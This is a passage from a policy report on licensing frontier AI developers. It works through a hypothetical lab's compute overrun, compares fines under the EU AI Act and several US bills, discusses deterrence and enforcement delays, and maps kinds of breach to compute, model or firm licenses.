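Tarn could evade the order by copying the weights before the cutoff and running the model on a few hundred chips of its own, or by moving to a provider abroad. Governments can be slow to respond. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not put the company on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods to it, until November 23, 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated for months before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

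### How large the penalties are

No current law or bill described here limits the compute of an individual run, so Tarn's overrun would not in itself break any of them. Their penalties still show how much legislators have been willing to charge, so the table applies them to a 37-day breach, the length of Tarn's overrun.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Company with $10 billion in yearly revenue | Tarn, with $40 million |
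|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million | €15 million |
| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million | None, because Tarn's revenue is below $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), for breaking its reporting rules | $1 million a day | $37 million | $37 million |
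| FRONTIER Act (bill), for defying an emergency order | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if willful | $370 million | $370 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | $74 million or $740 million | None, because its system earns less than $500 million |

The New York figures come from The Paypers, a payments news site, and the AI Kill Switch Act figures come from Broadband Breakfast. A $1 million fine would add about 1 percent to the cost of Tarn's extra training. It would matter even less to a company with billions in revenue, though the publicity might still hurt.

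Whether a fine deters also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose Tarn expects the stronger model to earn $200 million more than the extra training cost, and the regulator discovers one overrun in four. If Tarn could keep the model after paying, the fine would have to exceed $800 million for the overrun to lose money on average. Only the daily penalties could reach that amount, and they would take several months. A fine based on turnover does little to deter laboratories that are funded by investors. A licensing law could set the maximum at 3 percent of turnover or ten times the cost of the unapproved compute, whichever is higher. For Tarn that would be about $900 million, which might bankrupt it, so the regulator should be able to order the model deleted instead.

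Besides fining a developer, the European Commission can ask it to recall a model, and *Article 93* lets the Commission make the developer's own promises binding. If the developer refuses a recall, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101*, up to the same maximum. Periodic penalty payments would put more pressure on a company that kept refusing, but the article mentions them without giving a rate.

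EU fines will also be slow. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission's first cases against large online platforms under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year. He adds that the unit overseeing the most powerful models is small, and cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

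### Which license reaches which breach

A regulator that issues all three licenses could use the compute provider's records to prove Tarn's overrun, the model license to stop the model, and the firm license to deal with the managers. A legislature that can pass only one license should choose the one that best addresses the breaches it fears most.

| Breach | License that reaches it best | What the regulator should do |
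|---|---|---|
| Training past the approved compute | Model, with the provider's records as evidence | Order a return to the last checkpoint within the limit |
| Unapproved internal use | Firm, because examiners can see it | Suspend internal use of that model |
| Selling access to an unlicensed model | Model | Stop the sale |
| Publishing weights without permission | Firm, because nobody can recall the weights | Suspend new training and remove the managers responsible |
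| False reports to the regulator | Firm | Remove managers and limit growth |
| Repeated small breaches on different models | Firm | Limit growth until an outside reviewer confirms the repairs |
| Weak security at a rented data center | Compute | Bar the site from holding frontier weights |
| Training with no license at all | Compute, if the developer rents its chips | Cut off the customer |
| The same, in the developer's own data center | Firm | Fine the company and inspect its sites |
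| A provider that does not check its customers | Compute | Bar it from taking new frontier customers |
| Moving work to an affiliate or abroad | Firm | Enforce the order against the whole group |
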